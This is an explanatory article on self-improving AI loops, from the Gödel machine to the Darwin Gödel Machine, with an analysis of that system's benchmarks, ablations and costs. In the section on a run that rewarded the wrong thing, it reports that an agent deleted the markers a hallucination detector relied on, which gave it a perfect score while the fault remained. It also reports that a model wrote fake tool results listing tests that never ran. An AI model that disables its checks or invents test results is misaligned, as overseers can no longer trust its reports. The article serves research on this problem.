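# Self-referential improvement loops in AI: the experimental record from the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

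## What a self-referential improvement loop is

A self-referential improvement loop is a computer program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. The model is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance on a great deal of text. The program rewrites its scaffold, the code that sends the model prompts, gives it tools and combines its outputs. In most of these experiments, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay frozen. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first such loop on a language model, the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), coding agents edit their own code. Several more systems have appeared in 2026.

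Researchers study self-referential improvement loops to find out whether gains build on each other when a program improves the program that improves it. A better improver might find a still better one, and so on. Or the loop might find a few easy improvements and then stall, in which case it is just an indirect way of tuning code.

### From Good to the Gödel machine

The idea is much older than the software. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, expected an "explosion" once someone put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one (*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good, 1959). His better-known argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one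 of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The weak word there is "unquestionably", because a machine may well design a better machine and still not improve fast enough, round after round, to cause an explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the question as one of returns on reinvestment and borrows a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In self-improvement, k is the size of each gain relative to the previous one. Suppose the first round adds 10 units of ability. If k is 0.5, the later rounds add 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total never reaches 20. If k is 1, every round adds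 10. If k is 1.1, the twentieth round alone adds about 61.

Yudkowsky also gives a formula for the pessimistic case. If w units of work produce only log(w) of improvement, then feeding the improvement back in as extra work yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915. The program reinvests everything it gains but gets almost no further improvement from doing so. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, named the more hopeful assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

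Good left open how a machine would decide which redesigns to keep. EURISKO, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, partly addressed this by storing its own problem-solving rules as code that it could edit and test. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune the bad rules by hand.

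Schmidhuber's own proposal was to replace the human judge with mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program in two parts. One part acts in the world, and any ordinary learning algorithm will serve. The other part searches for proofs. The code also contains a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever the designer can assume about the environment, the starting program itself, and a utility function u. A typical choice for u is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life T:

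$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher works through pairs, each a candidate rewrite with an attempted proof, until it comes upon a proof of this inequality:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present program running})$$

Then the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side of the inequality already counts every better rewrite that the search might find later, because keeping the present program running means continuing to search. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that the method cannot get stuck at a local optimum. No second proof is needed about how the change will affect later self-modifications, because u includes those effects too. The theorem fixes the direction of each step, but it does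 not determine how many such proofs exist, how long the search for one takes, how large the gains are or what value k has.

### Testing in place of proof

Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove, however much computing power it has. For practical systems, the lack of suitable axioms is a more immediate problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent (a model with a scaffold that can read, write and run code) that receives a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. Proving that it helps would require axioms from which one could derive how a very large network will behave when its prompt changes.

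Zhang and colleagues call such proofs impossible in practice. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, put it a little more carefully, and probably better. Noise and uncertainty don't rule out a proof, since Schmidhuber's axioms can include probability theory. But someone has to supply an adequate model of the learning system and then find the proof, and both are very hard for complex systems.

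Practical loops test a change by running the new version on a set of tasks, and its score affects whether it is kept or used to produce later versions. Schmidhuber had already taken this approach in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which undid any self-modification that was not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

A measurement establishes much less than the proof would have. It covers only the tasks in the test, and it leaves out the value of the later self-modifications that a change makes possible. It is also noisy. Wu and colleagues built a small numerical loop that shows how much the noise matters. Over 40 rounds, the loop adjusted one setting of a program for computing integrals. The crudest variant adopted any change that did better on eight sampled problems. At one of two error tolerances, 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs adopted at least one change that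 was not a real improvement.

Their remedy is an error budget. The designer picks a total risk δ and allots δ/[j(j+1)] to the jth attempt to adopt a change. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the chance of ever adopting a non-improvement stays below δ, provided that each test is valid. This can take a lot of data. If δ is 5% and a change truly raises the score by five percentage points, then by their formula for one simple test, about 8,100 paired comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of accepting the change at the first attempt, and about 13,000 at the tenth. A more sensitive test could need fewer. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues thought it too expensive to run every new agent on a full coding benchmark.

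### What a loop can change

People use "self-improving" for programs that change quite different things. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent's current draft is part of neither. It is temporary state that the agent discards when the task ends.

The most limited loop changes only a solution. For example, a model writes a function, receives the error message and rewrites the function. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, classify this kind of extra effort as more search within a fixed setup.

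STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine change the scaffold. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that these edits are made in readable text or code, so people can compare versions, review them and roll them back. Editing the scaffold is also the only option for anyone who uses a model through a company's interface and cannot change its weights. But a model run without the scaffold loses any ability the scaffold provided.

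Other loops change the model's weights. Usually the model supplies training examples or chooses training settings, and a standard optimisation method updates the weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the model instead writes the program that edits the weights directly. *SIA* (2026) combines scaffold edits with weight updates.

How far a loop can go may depend on which part of the system it changes. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a frozen model sets an eventual ceiling, but that rewriting the scaffold could still widen what the agent can reach below it. This is a hypothesis, since they explicitly assume the ceiling and do not run the experiment they propose for testing the scaffold's effect, which would hold the model fixed and vary only the code around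 it.

### Where the self-reference comes in

Ordinary iterative refinement can be done with a short program called `improve`, which receives a piece of code, a way of scoring that code, and access to a language model. It sends the code to the model five times with a request for a better version, scores the five replies and returns the best. Given a function that plans delivery routes, `improve` may return one that plans shorter routes, and running it again on the result may shorten them further. However many rounds it runs, this loop is not self-referential, because every round uses the same `improve` and only the route planner changes.

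`improve` can also be given its own source code. A natural way to score each candidate version of `improve` is to run it on ten practice functions and average the quality of the results. The model writes five candidates. One of them might keep the three best replies instead of one and have the model combine them. If that candidate scores highest, it becomes the new `improve`. In the next round it searches for its own successor, which makes the loop self-referential. If each candidate still requests five versions of every practice function, scoring all five candidates takes 250 calls to the model, compared with five for one round on the route planner. STOP works in much the same way. Its starting program closely resembles `improve`, and Zelikman and colleagues call a program of this kind an improver.

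Rewriting scaffolds does not by itself make a loop self-referential. Zhang and colleagues contrast their system with an earlier one, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, in which a fixed "meta-agent" designs new agents and refines them according to their scores. Because the meta-agent does not change, a better agent does not speed up the search for the next one.

Even a properly self-referential loop may fail to compound. The score in the example measures how well a candidate improves practice functions, which is not quite the same as how well it improves improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that the two can diverge. Zhang and colleagues tried to bring the two abilities closer by using coding agents, since editing one's own code is a coding task. They still list as a key assumption that higher benchmark scores mean better self-modification. This is plausible, but fixing a bug in someone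 else's code is a different task from redesigning one's own tools. Their loop also cannot edit some of its parts, including the rules for choosing which agent to modify next, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software.

### The two benchmarks

Two sets of programming tasks matter most for understanding the scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues, such as bug reports, from software repositories on GitHub. The agent receives the repository and a description of the issue, then edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. "Verified" means that people filtered the original set to keep only solvable tasks. The tasks are all in Python, and a fix may need edits to several files.

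Polyglot contains exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file. Polyglot's developer, Paul Gauthier, uses it mainly to evaluate his own coding assistant, Aider. The public leaderboard allows a second try after the agent has seen the test results. Zhang and colleagues count only the first try, which the agent makes without seeing those results, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

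On both benchmarks, a percentage is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passed. A rise from 20% to 30% is an increase of ten percentage points but a relative increase of 50%, so it matters which one a paper reports. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If the model stays frozen, a rise has to come from the scaffold or from chance. An agent that would solve half of all such tasks in the long run will typically score about seven points too high or too low on a sample of 50. Zhang and colleagues add that models have probably seen SWE-bench in training.

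How large were the gains, and from what starting point? Did self-modification cause them, or did they come simply from more calls to the model and more attempts at a noisy test? Did they shrink as the loop went on? The last question is hard to answer because a percentage score cannot exceed 100. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove the elementary point that the gains on a bounded score that keeps rising must eventually shrink towards zero, so a flattening curve on SWE-bench does not by itself show that k is below 1.

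## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents that all descend from one simple agent written by people. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from the archive, has it edit its own scaffold, and tests the new version on coding tasks. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of a later version, so the agents form a tree rather than a single line.

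Zhang and colleagues released the system in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. "Gödel" refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and "Darwin" refers to the process like natural selection that replaces its proofs. Changes aren't guaranteed to help, but variants that perform better tend to leave more descendants.

### One iteration, step by step

The loop starts from an agent that Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple so that improvements would be easy to see. The agent consists of a frozen language model, one prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands in a shell without internet access. The other views, creates and edits files, but it can only show whole files, and the model has to rewrite the whole file to change one line.

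In each iteration, the system chooses a parent using a formula that favours agents with high scores and few working children. It then picks a coding task that the parent failed and sends the details to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, including the parent's source code, the log of its failed attempt, the GitHub issue, the parent's code change, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, in the form of an issue on the agent's own repository.

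The parent works on that issue as it would on any other coding task, except that the repository contains its own code. Agent 24 of the SWE-bench run came about in this way. Its parent could already view selected lines of a file but still had to rewrite the whole file to change anything. The suggestion was to drop the rewriting command and add one called `str_replace`, which finds an exact piece of text and swaps in new text, and which refuses to act if the old text is missing or occurs more than once. The parent made the change and also wrote five small tests for it. (The suggestions for agents 6 and 24 seem to have changed places in print, since each matches the other agent's code.)

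The new agent then goes through tests in stages. On SWE-bench it first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit a repository. A working agent goes on to 50 more tasks, and a strong one to a further 140, for 200 in total. Polyglot has only the first two stages, of 10 and 50 tasks. All of this happens in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with time limits, to limit the damage a faulty agent can do.

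Finally, the system adds the new agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met this condition, so about half of the self-modifications broke the agent.

A new agent can enter the archive without beating its parent. The system uses its score later, when choosing the next parent. In the simple loop that Wu and colleagues simulated, one lucky test result could cause a worse program to replace a good one. A lucky agent in the DGM gets more chances to be a parent than its ability warrants, but the agents it outscored stay available.

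Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its suggestions could put the answers into the agent's code. The prompt forbids fixes that suit only one issue or repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes. Every edit behind their best SWE-bench agent is a general-purpose feature, which supports this finding.

### How the system chooses a parent

Let α be an agent's score as a fraction and n the number of its working children. The agent's weight is

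$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the archive. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. Its midpoint is at a score of 50%, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises. The right-hand factor halves the weight when an agent has its first working child, cuts it to a third at the second, and so on.

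| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.119. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to become the next parent, and the system would pick it about 54% of the time if the archive held only these two.

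Zhang and colleagues describe the selection as "roughly proportional" to the score, but between 20% and 50% the weight rises much faster than that. A rise from 20% to 30% multiplies the weight by 2.5, where strict proportionality would multiply it by 1.5. An agent that scores 50% and has no children is more than ten times as likely to be the next parent as a childless agent that scores 20%. Its weight shrinks as it has children, and with ten of them it is slightly less likely to be chosen than the childless 20% agent. No weight reaches zero, so with enough iterations the system could return to any agent in the archive.

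The researchers use "open-ended exploration" to mean that the search keeps varied designs, including weak ones, and may branch from any of them. An agent with a poor score may contain a feature that becomes useful only after a later change.

The formula's n counts only working children, so an agent whose self-edits always produce broken ones keeps its full weight, however many iterations it wastes. The system does not directly measure how good an agent is at producing better agents, and uses the coding score as a proxy.

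### What the loop cannot change

A DGM agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts, the code that calls the model and the order in which it does things. The model's weights, the rule for admitting agents to the archive and the formula for choosing parents stay fixed. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the outer loop is in its own file, `DGM_outer.py`, separate from the agent's main file and its folder of tools.

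Zhang and colleagues left the outer loop fixed because of their computing budget. Scoring a selection rule would require running a search with it and seeing what it finds, whereas a coding agent can be scored on a set of coding tasks. They think that evolving the outer loop as well could take exponentially more computation. The outer loop is ordinary code, so an agent could in principle edit it.

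The diagnosis is also fixed, and I/O aside this may be the more important restriction.

(The I/O, or input and output, is a set reply format that the outer loop can read automatically.) In Zhang and colleagues' general description of the DGM, the parent agent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature. In their experiments, o1 did this instead, because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available to them. They see no fundamental obstacle to giving the job to the agent.

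As it stands, though, the same model, o1, decides what to improve at iteration 80 as at iteration 1, and it works from the same instructions. Those instructions also contain advice from experienced people about keeping tools general, avoiding loops that might never end, and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool. A better agent may make fewer mistakes when implementing the changes o1 requests, but it does not get better at thinking of changes. The DGM is therefore self-referential mostly in its implementation, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine was supposed to do the designing itself.

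### Setup, scores and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, with one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench, the agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, both to edit themselves and to take the tests. On Polyglot, they still edited themselves with Claude but took the tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, which made iterations faster and avoided the limits on calls to Claude.

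Because the model changes on Polyglot, the score is a weaker indicator of an agent's ability to improve itself. It measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while self-editing depends on how well the scaffold works with Claude. A feature that helps one model may do little for the other, and the best Polyglot agent scored only slightly higher than the initial agent when both ran on Claude.

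On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the initial agent to 50.0% for the best one. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% (7 tasks) to 38.0% (19 tasks). When the researchers ran the initial and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Three runs of the DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so the 38.0% was not a fluke, at least for a search guided by those tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench, so the result there comes from a single run. By a count of their published list, the 200 SWE-bench tasks also come from only three projects: 153 from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

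The human-built comparison on SWE-bench was OpenHands, which on 16 April 2025 was the best open-source entry whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. It ran on the same Claude model as the DGM and solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, compared with the DGM's 50.0%. That difference of two tasks is not meaningful at this sample size. Closed commercial systems scored higher than both.

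The DGM started from an agent much cruder than those people were already building around the same model, such as OpenHands, and its 30-point gain on SWE-bench brought it level with them. It is impressive that a program could do this without anyone designing the intermediate versions. But most of the gain repeated progress that human engineers had already made, and the result does not show that the loop could go further.

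On Polyglot, the best agent did score well above Aider, its human-built comparison. This comparison is less even, however, because Aider works with many models, whereas the DGM had fitted its agent to o3-mini and to tasks from the benchmark itself.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, probably mostly for testing. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350, so testing 41 working agents on 60 tasks each would cost roughly $14,000, not counting the 140 additional tasks for strong agents. With o3-mini, 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5. The cost of the loop therefore depends much more on the benchmark and the model than on the self-modification. Running fewer tests would save money but make the scores noisier.

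### What the winning agents had changed

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the initial one. In the order in which Zhang and colleagues list them, they are:

1. The agent checks its code change before submitting it. If the change is empty or touches only test files, the agent starts again, with up to three attempts in all.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. `str_replace` takes the place of rewriting whole files.
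4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent has the model summarise the older messages and then carries on.
5. The agent aims for three candidate solutions, runs existing tests from the repository on each, and has a model choose among them.
6. Each new attempt includes the earlier solutions and their test results in the prompt. The agent asks a model to choose only if several candidates tie for the best test score.

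These edits are sensible engineering, and a programmer who watched the initial agent fail for an afternoon might well have suggested several of them. The fifth edit is also less inventive than it looks, because the DGM found a good way to combine parts that people had already written. The initial agent's code already imported a function called `score_tie_breaker` for choosing among solutions and had a routine for running regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing behaviour.

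Some of the edits improve how the model works with files, while others mainly give it more tries at each task, which requires more calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. So part of the rise in the score reflects more computation per task, but the scores alone do not show how much.

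The best Polyglot agent ended up with similar features. It attempts a task up to three times and feeds the earlier test results into the next attempt. Its editing tool can show a range of lines, replace a string, insert text and undo an edit. After a later change, the agent also extracts error messages from the test output of several programming languages to show the model which tests failed and why.

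The two runs may agree because the search discovers features that are good in general, or because both started with the same ideas, which often leads searches to the same features. Both runs used o1 for the suggestions and Claude for the edits, and string replacement and repeated attempts were very likely in both models' training data.

How a change to an agent is implemented can matter as much as the idea behind it. Agents 6 and 24 both came from attempts to make file editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the old editing command and added separate modes for editing lines and pieces of text. The text mode replaced every occurrence of the old text, even where the change was unwanted. It also rejected an edit if the first or last three lines of the file changed too much, which would block some good fixes. Agent 24 used the simpler `str_replace` and scored 40.5%, compared with 23.3% for agent 6.

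Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show why it helps to try several versions of one idea. That is reasonable, but the 17-point gap overstates the effect of the editing tool because agent 24, unlike agent 6, had inherited the line viewer from its parent. The two scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3% fits 14 out of 60 and 40.5% fits 81 out of 200.

### The winning lineage and its two dips

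Two edits in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, produced agents that scored below their parents. Both times, the system later selected the weaker agent or one of its descendants, and the lineage went on to exceed all its earlier scores.

A loop that keeps only improvements would have discarded both agents. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, makes this the main argument for the archive in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It reports that some weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding features that led to large gains in their descendants.

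The selection formula makes such detours ordinary. Suppose an agent that scores 50% has its first working child, which scores 40%. The parent's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25 because it now has a child. The child enters the archive with a weight of 0.269, so it is slightly more likely than its parent to be selected next. Similarly, near the start of a run, if an agent that scores 20% has one child that scores 15%, the child has the higher weight.

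The lower scores may not reflect lower ability, however. With 60 tasks, chance alone typically shifts a score near 40% by about six points, so one or both of the "weaker" agents may have been as good as their parents. In that case, the archive would still have been useful, but for keeping good agents that scored badly by chance rather than weak agents that contained a promising idea. We can't tell from the lineage alone which of these happened, or whether a search without these two agents would have found another route.

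Agent 24 was the most important ancestor in the run, and many later agents built on it. It scored 40.5% and entered the archive with a weight of about 0.28, nearly six times the initial agent's weight before that agent had any children. If the published list of edits is in chronological order, the first three raised the score from 20.0% to 40.5%, and the last three raised it to 50.0%.

The list also shows that the chain of self-improvement was short. The system produced 80 agents, but the best one was only six generations removed from the initial human-written agent, so any gains could compound over only six steps.

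### A run that rewarded the wrong thing

The DGM can optimize any score that a program can compute, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on a fault in the agents themselves. When the context grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it listed six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI explains that the invented result then stayed in the agent's context, and the agent continued as if its code had passed the tests.

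To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a tool call. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and, only if it did, up to one more for using its tools. The researchers ran this version for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three tasks.

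Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 and seems to have made real progress. Edits in its lineage included better logging of tool calls and several attempted remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had changed the format of the log and removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then found no imitations, but the fault remained.

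A comment in agent 114's code describes the edit as a move to a "structured format", which could pass for ordinary tidying. The cheating need not have been deliberate, because a loop that selects for a score will favour any edit that raises it, whether the edit fixes the problem or disables the measurement. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code. They caught this case by reading the archived code changes that led to agent 114.

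The same trick would not work on SWE-bench, where the hidden tests run outside the agent and check only the code it submits. The hallucination detector was easier to defeat because it relied on markers that the agent's own code had to write.

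## Whether self-modification caused the gains

A search that tests many agents and keeps the good ones can raise a score even if the agents never get better at editing code. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench therefore doesn't by itself show that self-modification helped. To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, runs with one part of the system removed.

### What the comparison runs removed

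In the fixed-editor run, the archive and the formula for choosing parents stay the same, but the initial agent edits each chosen parent's code with its own crude tools, instead of the parent modifying itself. Later agents still build on earlier ones and can get better at coding tasks, but the editor never improves. Automated Design of Agentic Systems, the earlier system with a fixed meta-agent, works in much the same way.

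The latest-only run keeps self-editing but drops the archive. Each new agent replaces the one before it if it can still edit code. The greedy run keeps both self-editing and the archive, but the parent is always the agent with the highest score.

| Run | Who edits | Which agent is the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
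| Fixed editor | The initial agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Latest only | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | The parent | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

The fixed-editor run matters most for this question. Its editor never improved, yet the run gained 19 of the full DGM's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 points on Polyglot. About 60% of the rise on each benchmark can therefore be explained without self-reference. At face value, self-reference added at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. It may have added less, because the full DGM also cost more than twice as much to run.

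That 11-point gap also involves only a narrow kind of self-reference, because o1 decides what to change. The published pseudocode for the fixed-editor run differs from the full DGM's only in which agent carries out the edit, so the gap seems to measure how much a better coding agent helps in implementing o1's ideas.

A better programmer might help by producing working agents more often, as the last column of the table suggests. In the full DGM, 41 of 80 edits left a working agent, compared with 26 of 80 for the fixed editor. If each edit counts as an independent trial, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). This assumption slightly overstates the evidence, because many edits shared a parent. The latest-only run also produced 26 working agents, even though its agents edited themselves. But they had barely improved on the initial agent, so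 they were probably not much better at editing either.

Zhang and colleagues read the latest-only result as evidence for open-ended exploration. However, that run removes selection by score as well as the variety of the archive, so an edit that halves the agent's score becomes the basis for the next edit as long as the agent still works. The greedy run tests exploration better because it still selects for high scores and gives up only the branching from weaker agents. It recovers nearly 17 of the 27 points that separate the latest-only run from the full DGM on SWE-bench. Much of the archive's value may therefore come from letting the system go back after a bad edit.

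Self-editing without selection gained 3 points on SWE-bench, and selection without self-editing gained 19. Together they gained 30, 8 more than the sum of the separate gains. One would expect some excess if agents that are better at editing raise the score only when the search keeps them. But the standard error on those 8 points is about 6, so the excess may be due to chance.

### How much of the gap could be noise

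For two agents that solve fractions p₁ and p₂ of n tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 39% when the agent making the modifications was held fixed. The standard error of this 11-point gap is about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points. Self-reference could therefore have contributed anywhere from almost none to about two thirds of the total gain, which was from 20% to 50%. The Polyglot result is in the same direction, at 19 tasks against 14 out of 50, but the standard error of that gap is about 9 points, so it would be weak evidence of a difference on its own.

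Both agents faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but the totals alone do not allow one.

The figure of 200 tasks is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used for each comparison run's final score. The fixed editor's 39.0% and the latest-only run's 23.0% are whole numbers of tasks out of 200 (78 and 46) but not out of 60. Under the DGM's rules, an agent scoring about 23% would not normally have advanced to the 200-task test, so the researchers presumably scored it separately. The greedy run's 39.7% fits neither 60 nor 200 tasks. It could be 79 out of 199, for example if one task failed to run, or it could be an average. If the fixed-editor comparison used only 60 tasks, the standard error would be 9 points instead of 5.

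These calculations account for chance in the testing but not in the search. A good early edit, such as agent 24's, can shape the rest of a run, and a second run might not find it. Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which are consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. Based on those runs, a 95% range for a fourth would be about 41% plus or minus 11 points, and the fixed editor's 28% falls just outside it. This makes the evidence for the Polyglot gap somewhat stronger than test error alone suggests, though only for those 50 tasks. Nobody knows how much the fixed editor's score would vary if its run were repeated.

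Another problem is that the agent with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, give an example from TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents solve at a command line. Their starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the highest-scoring agent in each of two searches solved 19, an apparent gain of ten percentage points. The gain disappeared when they ran the agents three times on all 89 tasks. The two winners averaged 28.1% and 29.2%, and the starting agent averaged 29.2%.

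The DGM's lead over the fixed editor on Polyglot is also five tasks out of 50. Here, though, both agents were the best from their own searches, so luck should have inflated both scores. Testing the fixed editor's best agent on all 225 Polyglot tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with the DGM's best agent, would cost about $20 and cut the standard error of the comparison from 9 points to about 4.

### The same ablations with five runs each

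In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the fixed-editor and latest-only ablations with five runs per version. Jenny Zhang led both this project and the DGM work. Each agent in the new system has one part that solves tasks and another that edits the whole program, including itself. Unlike a DGM agent, it can therefore rewrite the procedure for deciding what to change.

One task was to write reward functions, which are scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. On a held-out version of the task, the initial agent scored 0.060, the fixed-editor runs had a median of 0.213, and the full system had a median of 0.372. The 95% intervals for the two medians do not overlap. The fixed editor achieved about half of the total gain, close to its 60% share in the DGM's coding runs.

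The other task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The full system scored 0.710, and the fixed editor's median was 0.0. Most of this gap comes from a formatting problem that the full system solved and the fixed editor usually didn't, so it is much weaker evidence for self-reference than it appears to be. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The fixed editor's median of zero means that at least three of its five runs never produced an agent that got past this problem.

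Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the editors directly by moving agents from finished runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editor and gave it 50 iterations to improve the task-solving part. From the same starting point, the median gain was 0.0 with the initial editor and 0.620 with the evolved editors. The gain was only 0.100 when they transferred the evolved task-solving part but kept the initial editor.

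This is good evidence that a loop can improve its own editor, and it is more direct than anything in the DGM's ablations. But the starting score was again zero because of the answer format, so part of the 0.620 came from getting the format right. The advantage also shrank when every agent could keep improving its own editor. After 200 iterations, runs that started from the initial agent reached 0.610 and runs that started from transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved editors seem to have sped up early progress more than they raised the final score.

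Editors from the DGM had a median gain of 0.0 on the same test, even though the researchers had customised the DGM by hand for the tasks on which those editors evolved. The test involved grading mathematics, so this result doesn't show that the editors fail to improve at coding. On the 50 Polyglot search tasks, the new system's median was 34.0% and the DGM's was 38.0%, so letting agents edit more of the loop brought no visible benefit there. The main Polyglot results have no fixed-editor version, so the evidence for coding comes from the DGM's single runs.

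### Unequal spending

On SWE-bench, the fixed-editor and latest-only runs cost about $10,000 each, less than half of the full DGM's $22,000. The full DGM cost roughly $730 per point gained, and the fixed editor $530. The full DGM spent $12,000 more than the fixed editor and gained 11 more points, or about $1,090 per additional point. Later points on a benchmark are usually harder to gain than early ones, so the higher price does not by itself count against self-modification. But the 11-point gap mixes the effect of self-editing with the effect of a larger budget.

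Most of the difference in cost probably comes from testing. Testing the fixed editor's 26 working agents on 60 tasks each would cost about $9,100, nearly its whole bill, compared with roughly $14,000 for the full DGM's 41. The full DGM spent more partly because its edits worked more often, so not all of the extra spending was an unfair advantage.

Still, $22,000 would have paid for about 176 iterations of the fixed-editor run instead of 80. At that run's observed success rate, 176 iterations would produce 57 working agents, compared with the full DGM's 41. Matching the 41 would take 126 iterations and about $16,000. If the fixed editor then reached 50%, self-editing would have helped only by breaking fewer agents. A lower score would suggest that improved editors also make better changes.

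Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in cost but argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates at a level that "may never match" the DGM's. The fixed editor's gains did taper off early, so spending more on it might have added very little. But this is a guess from one run that stopped at 80 iterations, and the fixed editor was still the cheaper way to reach 39%.

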